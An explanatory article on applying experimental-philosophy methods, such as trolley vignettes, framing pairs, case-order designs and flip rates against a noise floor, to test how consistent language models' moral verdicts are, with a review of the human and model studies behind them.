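# Testing the consistency of AI moral judgments with the methods of experimental philosophy

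## What experimental philosophers test, and why it bears on models

Experimental philosophy, or x-phi, studies philosophical questions by experiment. In most of its experiments, a researcher gives people a short written case, called a vignette, and asks for their judgment about it. In a moral case, the judgment is a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong". The researcher can then vary something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the cases or the wording of the question, and see whether the verdicts change. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test whether the models' moral verdicts are consistent.

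### Why philosophers began to run experiments

Moral philosophers have long argued from cases. A philosopher describes an imagined situation, reports what we would all say about it, and counts that judgment (an "intuition") against any theory that implies the opposite. But what we would all say is a claim about other people, and it can be false. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) describes the field as the use of systematic observation to test such empirical claims, which philosophers often take for granted.

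In one of their examples, the philosopher Christopher Hill asked people whether an injured soldier might be in severe pain while sincerely denying it, and reported that they all tended to dismiss the idea as absurd. Reuter and Sytsma later gave 57 people a short vignette about wounded soldiers who feel nothing until the battle ends, and 70.2% chose the description in which the soldier has a pain but doesn't feel it. Asking around is a poor way to find out what people think. Students who vote by a show of hands, for example, can see each other's answers and may want to please the lecturer. Experimenters therefore use individual questionnaires and analyze the replies statistically.

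The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* dates the experimental study of moral intuitions to the 1990s and divides it into two programmes. The positive programme builds theories from the intuitions people are found to have. The negative programme looks for evidence that intuitions depend on morally irrelevant factors, and argues that philosophers should therefore not rely on them. Some of this evidence concerns differences between groups, such as people from different cultures. The rest concerns judgments that change with how a researcher presents the case. This second kind of evidence applies most directly to a language model, because researchers can find it by testing a single judge.

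### Switch, Push and the disease case

Two vignettes recur throughout this literature. Both come from a puzzle that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced, and *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gave them their familiar form.

In Switch, you are walking beside a trolley track. A trolley is heading for five workmen. Its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. You can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one workman. May you throw it?

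In Push, you are on a footbridge over the track, and again a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. A very large man is leaning over the railing next to you. If you shove him, he will fall in front of the trolley and die, and the five will live. May you shove him?

Thomson wrote that everybody to whom she had put Push said no, and that everybody said yes to a close variant of Switch in which the trolley's driver does the turning. On Switch, she reported her own feeling that the bystander may act. In another variant, the person at the switch is a mayor who has promised that no trolley will ever use the side track, and the one person on it is a hospital patient having lunch there because of that promise. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley, and found to her "great surprise" that some people disagreed. Later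 experiments found the same broad pattern, but not unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues put such cases to people in a brain scanner, most accepted the switch and fewer accepted the push.

Someone can say yes to Switch and no to Push without contradiction, because the facts differ. Thomson argues that the difference matters because shoving a man off a bridge violates a serious right of his even if he survives, while turning a trolley onto a track does not in itself violate anybody's rights. Even if her reason is a bad one, the two verdicts are consistent. A verdict on Switch becomes a problem when it depends on something other than the facts of the case.

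In the disease case, even the facts are the same in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

| | Gain version | Loss version | What happens in both |
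|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | "200 people will be saved" | "400 people will die" | 200 live and 400 die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

Since 600 people are at risk, saving 200 and losing 400 are the same outcome, and the two descriptions of the gamble are also equivalent. The gamble saves 200 people on average (one third of 600), so both programmes have the same expected number of survivors. A person may reasonably prefer either one, but it is hard to defend preferring the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other. Of the 152 people who read the gain version, 72% took the certain option, compared with 22% of the 155 who read the loss version. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of such people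 would choose differently depending on which version they read.

### Three things an experimenter can change

Experimenters work with matched pairs: two versions of a vignette or question that differ in one factor only. The factors fall into three families.

Order is the simplest thing to change, because the text of each case stays the same. A case-order effect occurs when the verdict on one case depends on which case came before it. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) describes how people find it less acceptable to divert the trolley in Switch when they have just judged Push. The order of answers within a single question can also matter. If "permissible" is chosen more often when it is listed first, that is an option-order effect.

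A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts or wording the same question differently. The disease case is the standard example. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, gives a more plainly moral one, in which a man on a pier sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. The question is worded in terms of either the people he would save or the people he would kill.

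The third family consists of irrelevant features, details that should make no moral difference. An experimenter might tell the same story about "you" and about a stranger, and check whether the act gets a harsher verdict in one version. Tobia et al. tested philosophers with a change of this kind, though they class it as framing. Calling a detail irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, and the experimenter has to make it before the experiment starts. Thomson points out that Switch might look different if the five on the track were Mafia members in workmen's clothes who had tied the one workman down. A judge who changed the verdict for that reason would not be inconsistent. An experimenter can safely vary the workman's hair colour but not his age, because some people think that age matters when lives are at stake.

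In a between-subjects design, each person reads one version of the pair, and the researcher compares groups. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand. The disease experiment used this design, so its results show how far answers differed between the groups but cannot identify any individual who reversed. In a within-subjects design, everyone reads both versions, so the researcher can see which individuals reverse. The drawback is that someone who has just read that 200 people will be saved may recognise the second version as the same problem and repeat the earlier answer to look consistent.

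Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, avoided this problem by using a second story. Each participant read one problem about a disease and another about a nuclear meltdown, one worded in terms of saving and the other in terms of dying, so everyone saw both wordings without reading the same story twice. Studies of case order usually combine the two designs. In the first experiment by Mihailov and colleagues, all 162 participants judged both Switch and Push on a six-point scale, in randomly assigned order. Case was a within-subjects factor and order a between-subjects one. To measure only the difference between the cases, researchers counterbalance the order, which means running both orders equally often so that order effects cancel out.

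### Asking a language model for a verdict

A researcher sends a language model a text called the prompt. In a vignette experiment, the prompt normally contains the case, the question and the permitted answers, perhaps with an instruction to reply in one word. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This random picking is called sampling, and it means that the same prompt can produce "permissible" on one run and "wrong" on the next.

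A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that only two answers are in play, "permissible" with a score of 2 and "wrong" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "permissible" comes up 73% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the higher-scoring answer wins practically every time. (Small numerical differences between runs can still change a reply now and then.) A run at temperature zero therefore hides how close the contest was, since a model that leans 51 to 49 gives the same steady answer as one that leans 99 to 1.

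A researcher can measure how strongly a model leans towards one answer by reading the probabilities of the answer words, if the model's provider makes them available. Otherwise, the researcher has to send the prompt many times and count the answers. If the true probability is 73%, the share counted over 100 runs will typically be off by about four percentage points. Neither number measures moral confidence, because a model may favour a particular word or position in the list of answers regardless of the case.

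It also matters whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers, as many current models do by default. An immediate answer depends only on the prompt, while an answer given after reasoning also depends on several paragraphs of sampled text, so two runs can follow different arguments to opposite verdicts. In each run, the final word may have a probability near 100% because the paragraphs before it have already determined the verdict. For a reasoning model, counting verdicts over repeated runs therefore tells a researcher much more than the probability of the last word does.

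Unless a memory feature is switched on, a model starts each new conversation with no record of earlier ones. This makes it easy to give the same model both versions of the disease case without the first answer affecting the second. To study the effect of case order, researchers put both cases in one conversation instead.

### Four things that "consistent" can mean

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer to the same question. A researcher can test this by sending a model the Switch case twenty times, word for word, and checking whether its verdict changes.

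Another kind of consistency is giving the same answer to equivalent versions of a question. Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of frame to a change of viewpoint, which should not reverse the relative heights of two neighbouring mountains. A judge can answer each version the same way every time and still fail this test, by always taking the certain option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, thinks that people are like this. He reports feeling the pull of both answers to the disease case at once, along with the conviction that they cannot both be right. On his account, each intuition may be entirely stable, but the two contradict each other. If he is right, repeating the same version of a question will never reveal a framing effect.

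Choices can also fail to fit a single ranking. Suppose a model judges lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than lying. The model might give the same three verdicts when the questions are repeated or reworded, but no ranking from worst to least bad fits all three. Together they violate transitivity, the requirement that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Tversky and Kahneman mention transitivity among the axioms that economists use as criteria of rational choice.

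Finally, experimental philosophers test whether people's verdicts fit the principles they state. After their trolley cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, specifically whether using one person's death as a means of saving others is better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving them. Someone who condemns Push, accepts Switch and answers "the same" needs another reason to distinguish the two cases. Agreement between principle and verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people may fit the principle to the verdicts they have just given. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases influenced which principles philosophers later endorsed.

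These inconsistencies matter to anyone who takes moral advice from a model. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses. If the answer varies when the question is repeated, the advice she gets depends on chance, and she can't tell from a single answer that another might have been the opposite. If it varies with wording, "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep quiet?" may both get a yes, and she will probably ask the one that suits what she already wanted to do. A friend might be just as easy to sway, but a friend advises only a few people, while a popular model can push everyone who uses the same wording in the same direction. She may also ask the model to compare reporting him, speaking to him privately and saying nothing, two at a time. If its choices are circular, each option loses to another, and what she does depends on when she stops asking.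 She may also remember the model's reason better than its verdict. If the reason was that honesty comes before loyalty, she can apply that rule next time without asking, but she will reach a different answer from the model's if its verdicts don't follow the rule.

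## Turning a vignette experiment into a test of a model

A researcher can often run one of these experiments on a language model by sending the published vignette word for word as a prompt, but the replies are harder to handle. Some contain no verdict, and verdicts can differ between runs of the same prompt. A thousand replies also look like a survey of a thousand people, even though a single model wrote them all.

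### Building the pair and running it

To test whether wording affects a model's verdict on Switch, a researcher can ask in one version whether you may save the five by throwing the switch, and in the other whether you may kill the one by throwing it. The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, including details with no moral content. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which Oh and Demberg took dilemmas on which GPT models had shown human-like preferences and changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the preferences reversed, and an experimenter who had changed the story at the same time would have attributed the reversals to the story.

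It helps to build a separate variant for each feature of the prompt suspected of influencing the answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) uses seven variants of a trolley prompt. One swaps the order of "Yes" and "No", and another replaces the opening words "You know the Trolley Problem" with a full description of the tracks and the people on them. The study ran the original prompt 1,000 times and each variant 100 times.

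Someone other than the writer should then check that the change is irrelevant. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), two experts read dilemmas to which the researchers had added distracting details. After 30 vignettes, they agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant.

The next choice is whether to present the versions of a vignette in separate conversations or in a shared one, where the first answer can affect the second. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) covers both arrangements, using a story about a risky decision that ends either badly or harmlessly. People judge the decision-maker more harshly when they read only the bad ending than when they read only the harmless one, and the gap shrinks on most questions when they read both. With one ending per conversation, GPT-4 rated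 the decision as more reckless and more negligent after the bad ending. With both endings in one conversation, those two differences disappeared. Claude 2.1's differences on the same two questions shrank but stayed large, while Llama 2's grew. A result from one arrangement therefore may not hold in the other, although the two experiments also differed in that only the one with separate conversations asked for probability estimates before revealing the ending.

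The researcher then sends each version many times, alternating between them in case the provider changes the model partway through. Some of the replies will be unusable. In one of the studies by Almeida and colleagues, Llama 2 always wrote long replies instead of choosing an option, and in another only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 replies were valid. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes software that strips stray characters, flags apologies and refusals, and matches what remains to a permitted answer or marks it as inconclusive.

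Discarding the refusals can distort the comparison between versions. Suppose a model would answer "permissible" in 70 of 100 runs and "wrong" in the other 30 on both the "save" and "kill" versions of Switch, but the word "kill" triggers a refusal in exactly the runs that would have ended in "wrong". The "kill" version then gives 70 "permissible" answers and 30 refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, the share of "permissible" answers is 70% in the "save" version and 100% in the "kill" version, so the exclusions alone produce a framing effect of 30 percentage points. It is safer to count refusals as a third outcome and report how often each version produced one.

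### A thousand runs are not a thousand people

The gain version of the disease case was judged by 152 different people, whereas a thousand runs of one prompt all come from one model. Those runs estimate the probability that this model, at this temperature, gives this answer to this text, with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points. They don't show how the model would answer a different dilemma or how a different model would answer this one.

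Almeida and colleagues compare the spread of a model's answers to the spread of opinion in a population. The comparison is convenient as a description, but the researcher partly chooses how much a model's answers vary. Almeida and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because its answers varied so little at the default of 1, and human populations have no equivalent setting. Giving each run an invented identity doesn't make the runs a population either. Schelb and colleagues had three models answer a questionnaire about beliefs on sex and gender under names that suggested different sexes and ethnic groups. The answers hardly varied with the name, though they varied a great deal between models.

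To say something about moral dilemmas in general, a researcher has to sample dilemmas. Psychologists met a version of this problem long ago with the words and sentences they used as test material, and Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. The arithmetic shows why more runs can't replace more dilemmas. Suppose that the size of a framing effect differs from dilemma to dilemma, with a standard deviation τ. A researcher who tests *m* dilemmas, with *n* runs of each version, estimates the average effect with a standard error of about

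√( τ²/*m* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*mn*) ),

where *p* is the probability of the verdict. The first term comes from the choice of dilemmas and the second from the randomness of individual runs. Let τ be 20 percentage points and *p* be 50%. One dilemma with 1,000 runs per version gives a standard error of 20 points, and a million runs would barely improve on that. Forty dilemmas with 25 runs per version cost exactly the same number of calls and bring the error down to about 4 points.

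The same reasoning applies to wordings and models. The question can be worded in terms of killing in many ways, so the effect of a single sentence with "kill" in it may come from some other feature of that sentence. A claim about language models in general requires testing models from several developers, since two versions from one company probably share much of their training.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

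The usual measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes between two versions of a prompt. Because a model samples its words at random, some verdicts would change even if the two versions were identical. Researchers therefore need to compare any flip rate found after rewording with the flip rate between identical prompts, called the noise floor.

If a model gives verdict A with probability *p*, two runs on the same vignette disagree when only one of them gives A. The chance of that is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a model that gives verdict A 90% of the time, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A researcher who rewords the vignette and finds a flip rate of 20% therefore has almost no evidence that the rewording changed the model's verdicts. With 100 pairs of runs, the disagreement rate for the original wording would vary by about four points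 from one batch to another.

The same reasoning shows how large a change a given flip rate implies. If rewording shifts the probability of verdict A from *p* to *q*, the expected flip rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of verdict A before rewording | Noise floor | What a true flip rate of 20% after rewording would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Impossible if the runs are independent |
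| 90% | 18% | Probability of A fell to 87.5% |
| 99% | 2% | Probability of A fell to about 81% |

For a model that is almost always steady, then, a 20% flip rate is strong evidence that the wording matters. The 50% row shows a defect in the measure. When *p* is one half, the formula gives 50% whatever *q* is, so a rewording could move the model from an even split to near-unanimity without changing the flip rate. Comparing the share of verdict A in each version would reveal the change, which is a good reason to report both figures.

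The floor also has to be calculated separately for each dilemma. Suppose a model gives verdict A 99% of the time on half of the dilemmas and 50% of the time on the rest. The average of the two floors is 26%. Averaging the probabilities first, to 74.5%, and then applying the formula gives 38%, which could lead a researcher to dismiss a real effect as noise. Running the model at temperature zero brings the floor close to zero, but a rewording that shifts the model from 51–49 to 49–51 will then flip the verdict every time, so a trivial change will look like a complete reversal.

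### Eight published studies on four early models

Almeida and colleagues reran eight published or forthcoming studies on four models released in 2023 (GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b). They usually ran each study 100 times on each model. For seven of the studies, they averaged the answers in each condition and calculated the correlation between the models' averages and people's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

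| Study | GPT-4 and people | Other models and people |
|---|---|---|
| When deception is permissible | .96 | .82 (Gemini Pro only) |
| Which moral values matter | .82 | .57 to .85 |
| Whether someone broke a rule | .92 | .59 to .65 |
| Hindsight, one ending shown | .84 | .44 to .75 |
| Hindsight, both endings shown | .96 | .82 to .95 |
| Whether consent is valid | .58 | .13 and .39 |
| Who caused an outcome | .68 | −.01 to .40 |

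GPT-4 came closest to people overall, but no model matched them well on consent. People thought that an adult who could have considered a decision carefully but didn't bother had consented at least as validly as one who did consider it. The models rated the careless adult's consent as less valid, which is closer to the standard view among philosophers and lawyers, so a mismatch with human answers is not automatically a fault.

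High correlations can mislead too. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked models and people to judge a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it. Across the four versions of the story, a small Llama model's average ratings correlated at .92 with people's. Yet the model gave the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspapers almost the same rating for moral character, 4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale.

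The eighth study is the best known. A company chairman starts a programme purely for profit after hearing that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. In Joshua Knobe's original experiment, 82% of people said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% said he intentionally helped it. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 output "intentional" in every valid run of the harm version and never in the help version.

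Those models reproduced the human effect and exaggerated it, and Almeida and colleagues found the same tendency in several of the other studies. The way psychologists measure effects partly explains this. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the averages differ by one point, *d* is 0.5 when the standard deviation is two points and 2 when it is half a point.

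The models' answers varied less than people's in most of the studies, with rule-breaking as the main exception. In the hindsight study with one ending, the average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people. That difference alone would multiply *d* by about 1.8. The largest human effect in that study was 0.83, while the significant effects in models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The narrower spread explains some of the exaggeration, but the larger of these effects must also reflect wider gaps between the averages.

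### The "correct answer" effect

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found an extreme form of low variation in an older model, text-davinci-003, commonly known as GPT-3.5. They ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large psychology replication project, about 1,000 times each at the default temperature. They couldn't analyze six of the studies as planned because the model gave the same answer almost every time to a question the analysis depended on. They called this the "correct answer" effect and required the same answer in at least 99% of runs to count it.

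On the Push question, the model judged shoving the man impermissible in all 1,030 runs, whereas 17% of people in Many Labs 2 called it permissible. On Switch, the model judged the action permissible in 36% of runs. When the researchers told the model to answer Push as a person with a randomly chosen age, race, religion and education, it still judged the shove impermissible in all 982 usable runs.

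Such unanimity might reflect a firm stance or merely a habit of answering, so Park and colleagues tried to separate the two by reversing the order of the options. Six of the nine "correct answers" they examined survived the reversal, including the verdict on Push. The model's political self-description changed, from strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order to strongly liberal in 99.3% with the reversed order. Both times the model had nearly always picked the last option on the list, so its near-unanimous answers were evidence of a response-form bias, not of its politics.

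Almeida and colleagues repeated the political question with their four models and reversed the options for half of the runs. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 always answered "moderate", which the researchers took as a sign that the order no longer mattered. But "moderate" is the middle option on the seven-point scale, so it stays in the same place when the scale is reversed. A model that tends to pick the middle option would have produced the same result.

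### Whether newer models still exaggerate

Wu and Dreher again found both low variation and exaggerated effects in 2026, though not in every case. The models they tested, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the highest possible rating on all three questions about the doctor's sense of duty in 45% to 71% of their answers. In two versions of the story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rating for duty never varied. People rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. Three of the five models showed roughly twice that difference, and the other two showed a smaller one. These differences are in raw scale points, so the models' low variation cannot have inflated them. All five models also rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more motivated by a wish to help others, while people's ratings of that motive didn't change.

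More recent models also show the pattern when they imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) later updated *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* with a test of Claude Opus 5.5, asking it to answer as each of 1,052 American adults. When the model knew only a person's demographic details, the spread of its survey answers was 70% of the real spread, and its effects in five experiments were typically 8.2 times too large. With long interviews and survey answers in the prompt, the figures improved to 87% and 4.9 times. The older GPT-4o showed little loss of spread in the same test, so newer models do not necessarily match people more closely.

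Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, blame the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which rewards answers that most raters like and so favours typical opinions over unusual ones. They trained their own model, Chiron, to reproduce the spread of human answers. In experiments it was not trained on, its estimates of Cohen's *d* were off by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the leading general-purpose models. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because Chiron was also trained directly on the results of other experiments.

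One recent result seems to contradict this, but the human effects it tested were close to zero. In the two experiments of *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), those effects were 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not significantly overestimate them, and a simulation in which the treatment did nothing would have matched them just as well.

All of this recent work uses models as stand-ins for human respondents, so it is only indirect evidence about the verdicts a model gives as itself. It does suggest that anyone comparing models with people should report framing effects in raw percentages or scale points as well as *d*, because a larger *d* in a model may mean only that its answers vary less.

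### When the model already knows the case

Switch and Push appear in many textbooks, articles and online discussions, and much of that text ends up in training data. A model learns to continue text in likely ways, so if a prompt closely resembles a passage that appears often in its training data, it may give the familiar answer even when the details have changed. The training data may also include the paper that reports how people responded to a published experiment. The model could then reproduce a human effect that its answers to new material would not show. The prompt "You know the Trolley Problem" is an extreme case of relying on training data, since it names a case without describing it.

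Experimenters can test for recall by keeping the structure of a case and changing its setting. Schelb and colleagues rewrote the choice in Switch as one about a crashing aeroplane. GPT-4o diverted the trolley in every run but took the equivalent action in the aeroplane case in only 75.2%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, the figure fell from 100% to 45.6%. Four other models stayed at 100%. Recall would produce such drops, but they might also come from some feature of the aeroplane case that the experimenters thought irrelevant but that affected the models' answers. Staying at 100% doesn't rule out recall either, because a model may have learned the pattern of sacrificing one to save five along with its usual answer.

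Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did the reverse by keeping nearly all the words and changing the meaning. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and altered a word or two in each. In one, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now cut it off "to shave him". In another, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became a campaign to release "rightfully convicted" ones. A group of 374 people rated either the old or the new versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and several models rated both.

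People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, the old and new ratings correlated at .54 for people and .99 for GPT-4o-mini, so the model rated the new scenarios almost as if they were the old ones. The correlation for Llama 3.1 70B was lower, at .80. These are small or older models, and the figures shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones. The figures also don't prove that the models had memorized these exact sentences, since overlooking a changed word would produce the same result. But the design catches a fault that an ordinary consistency test would reward, because a model that overlooks changes in meaning will also overlook changes in wording and so have a low flip rate.

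The most direct remedy is to write new cases. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses 12 new scenarios, based on an unpublished database and chosen by a moral philosopher from a larger set. Other studies disguise existing material. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses dilemmas from Reddit, a discussion site whose text is common in training data. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post, and the researchers then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the original forum. Only 7.2% of the posts passed all three checks, which shows how hard it is to disguise a familiar kind of text. A model's failure to name the source is also weak evidence that the story wasn't in its training data.

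Recall of published studies can't explain every match with human judgment. The deception study that Almeida and colleagues reran was still an unpublished manuscript, yet GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at .96, higher than on the much-cited questionnaire about moral values. Once new vignettes are published, however, later models may have seen them in training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes its scenarios, with a warning that later models' results on them should not count as evidence about unseen cases. A researcher who plans to test next year's models therefore has to keep some vignettes unpublished.

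## Whether the order of cases changes the verdict

To test for a case-order effect, a researcher gives two vignettes, Switch and Push, to two groups of people. One group judges Switch first and the other judges Push first. Both groups read the same words, so if random assignment has made them otherwise alike, a difference in their verdicts on Switch must come from the second group having already read and judged Push.

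### How the effect is calculated

Call the two cases A and B. The AB group judges A first and the BA group judges B first, which gives the researcher four averages. Let A₁ be the average verdict on A when it comes first and A₂ the average when it comes second, and likewise for B. Then

effect on A = A₂ − A₁, and effect on B = B₂ − B₁.

The verdict in first position is the baseline, because nothing came before it.

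Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 participants five ways of saving three railway workers at the cost of one stranger's life. Half of the participants began with Push and ended with Switch, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order. Participants rated on a six-point scale whether the man in the story should act. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, while Push averaged 2.16 in both positions. The share of participants who rejected turning the train in Switch was 32% when they judged it first and 68% when they judged it last.

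That effect is unusually large. Wiegmann and colleagues had put three intermediate cases between Push and Switch so that each case closely resembled the one before it. In the earlier studies they reviewed, a preceding case lowered the average verdict on Switch but did not turn approval into disapproval.

Many researchers look instead at whether the gap between the two cases depends on the order. The gap is A₁ − B₂ in the AB group and A₂ − B₁ in the BA group, and the difference between these gaps is

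(A₁ − B₂) − (A₂ − B₁) = −(effect on A + effect on B).

For Switch and Push in this experiment, the gaps were 1.92 and 0.52, a difference of 1.40, which matches the formula. But a researcher who compares only the gaps can miss an order effect. If A drops by half a point after B, and B rises by half a point after A, the two effects cancel out in the formula and the gap is the same in both orders. Reporting the effect on each case separately is therefore safer.

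### Philosophers change their verdicts too

In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professional philosophers' verdicts on cases such as Switch depend less than other people's on what they have just read. They recruited three groups online: philosophers with a graduate degree in the subject, academics with an advanced degree in another field, and people with no advanced degree. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The main measure was the share who gave both actions in a pair the same rating.

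| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The table makes it hard to believe that ethicists are much better than everyone else. It doesn't show that they are worse, because the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. If the philosophers who read the cases in each order were otherwise alike, at least 19% of them would have answered this comparison differently had they read the cases in the other order.

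The study also used moral luck pairs and action-omission pairs. In a moral luck pair, two people behave equally badly but with different results, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. An action-omission pair compares doing harm with letting it happen, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer one. Order affected judgments about both kinds of pair, again by about as much for philosophers as for others. The action-omission results are harder to interpret because order shifted judgments in opposite directions in the two pairs.

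After the cases, participants judged some general principles, including the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which would justify rating Push as worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck pair was also taken into account. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to rate the two actions differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. For the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

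Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine didn't depend on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them saw no connection between an abstract principle and the trolley cases from much earlier in the questionnaire. Philosophers did see the connection, and on his interpretation some of them chose the principle that fitted the verdicts they had given. A reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected in the comments that some moral philosophers recommend working back from verdicts to a principle. Schwitzgebel replied that the order of the cases had influenced those verdicts, so a principle drawn from them would reflect an influence that the philosopher would reject.

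We can't infer from this how much published moral philosophy depends on the order in which its authors met the cases. In a preliminary look at papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relation between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

### Why Push changes Switch but not the reverse

People are less likely to accept Switch when they have just judged Push, but judging Switch first has little effect on their verdict about Push. Wiegmann and colleagues found this asymmetry in several earlier studies. In one of them, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants accepted turning the trolley when Switch came first and 78% when it came second. For the push, the figures were 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Because participants split almost evenly on Push, their verdicts could have shifted in either direction, so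 the asymmetry can't arise just because everyone already rejects Push as firmly as the scale allows.

The individual answers in the five-case experiment show the same pattern. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 also rejected Switch at the end. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 had changed to rejecting the action by the time they reached Push.

One explanation is that imagining yourself shoving a man to his death is upsetting, and the feeling may last long enough to affect the verdict on Switch. Someone who starts with Switch is calmer when weighing five lives against one, but that calculation has little influence once the thought of pushing the man upsets them.

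Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann developed a rival explanation based on the causal structure of the cases. Push has a single causal chain, in which the shove kills the man and his body stops the trolley. In Switch, turning the trolley leads to the rescue along one path and to the death along another. A person who has just judged Push is thinking about how an act leads to a death. Switch also has such a path, so its death becomes more noticeable. A person who has just judged Switch is thinking about how an act leads directly to a rescue, and Push has no such path.

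Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that people feel a need to justify forbidding something but rarely to justify allowing it. Someone who rejects Push may settle on a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which would also make Switch wrong. But someone who accepts Switch may never have formulated a reason that could be applied to Push.

### Replacing the victims with teacups

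Mihailov and colleagues tested the emotional explanation by making the cases less upsetting. Their first experiment, with the ordinary cases, had produced the usual asymmetry, in which order affected judgments of Switch (Cohen's *d* = 0.60) but had no detectable effect on judgments of Push.

They then replaced the shove with a trapdoor operated from a distance. The gap between the two cases still depended on the order (*d* was 0.52 with Switch first and 0.24 with the trapdoor first), but the order did not significantly change judgments of either case alone. This is weak evidence against the emotional explanation, because imagining dropping a man onto a railway track can provoke emotion even when it is done from a distance.

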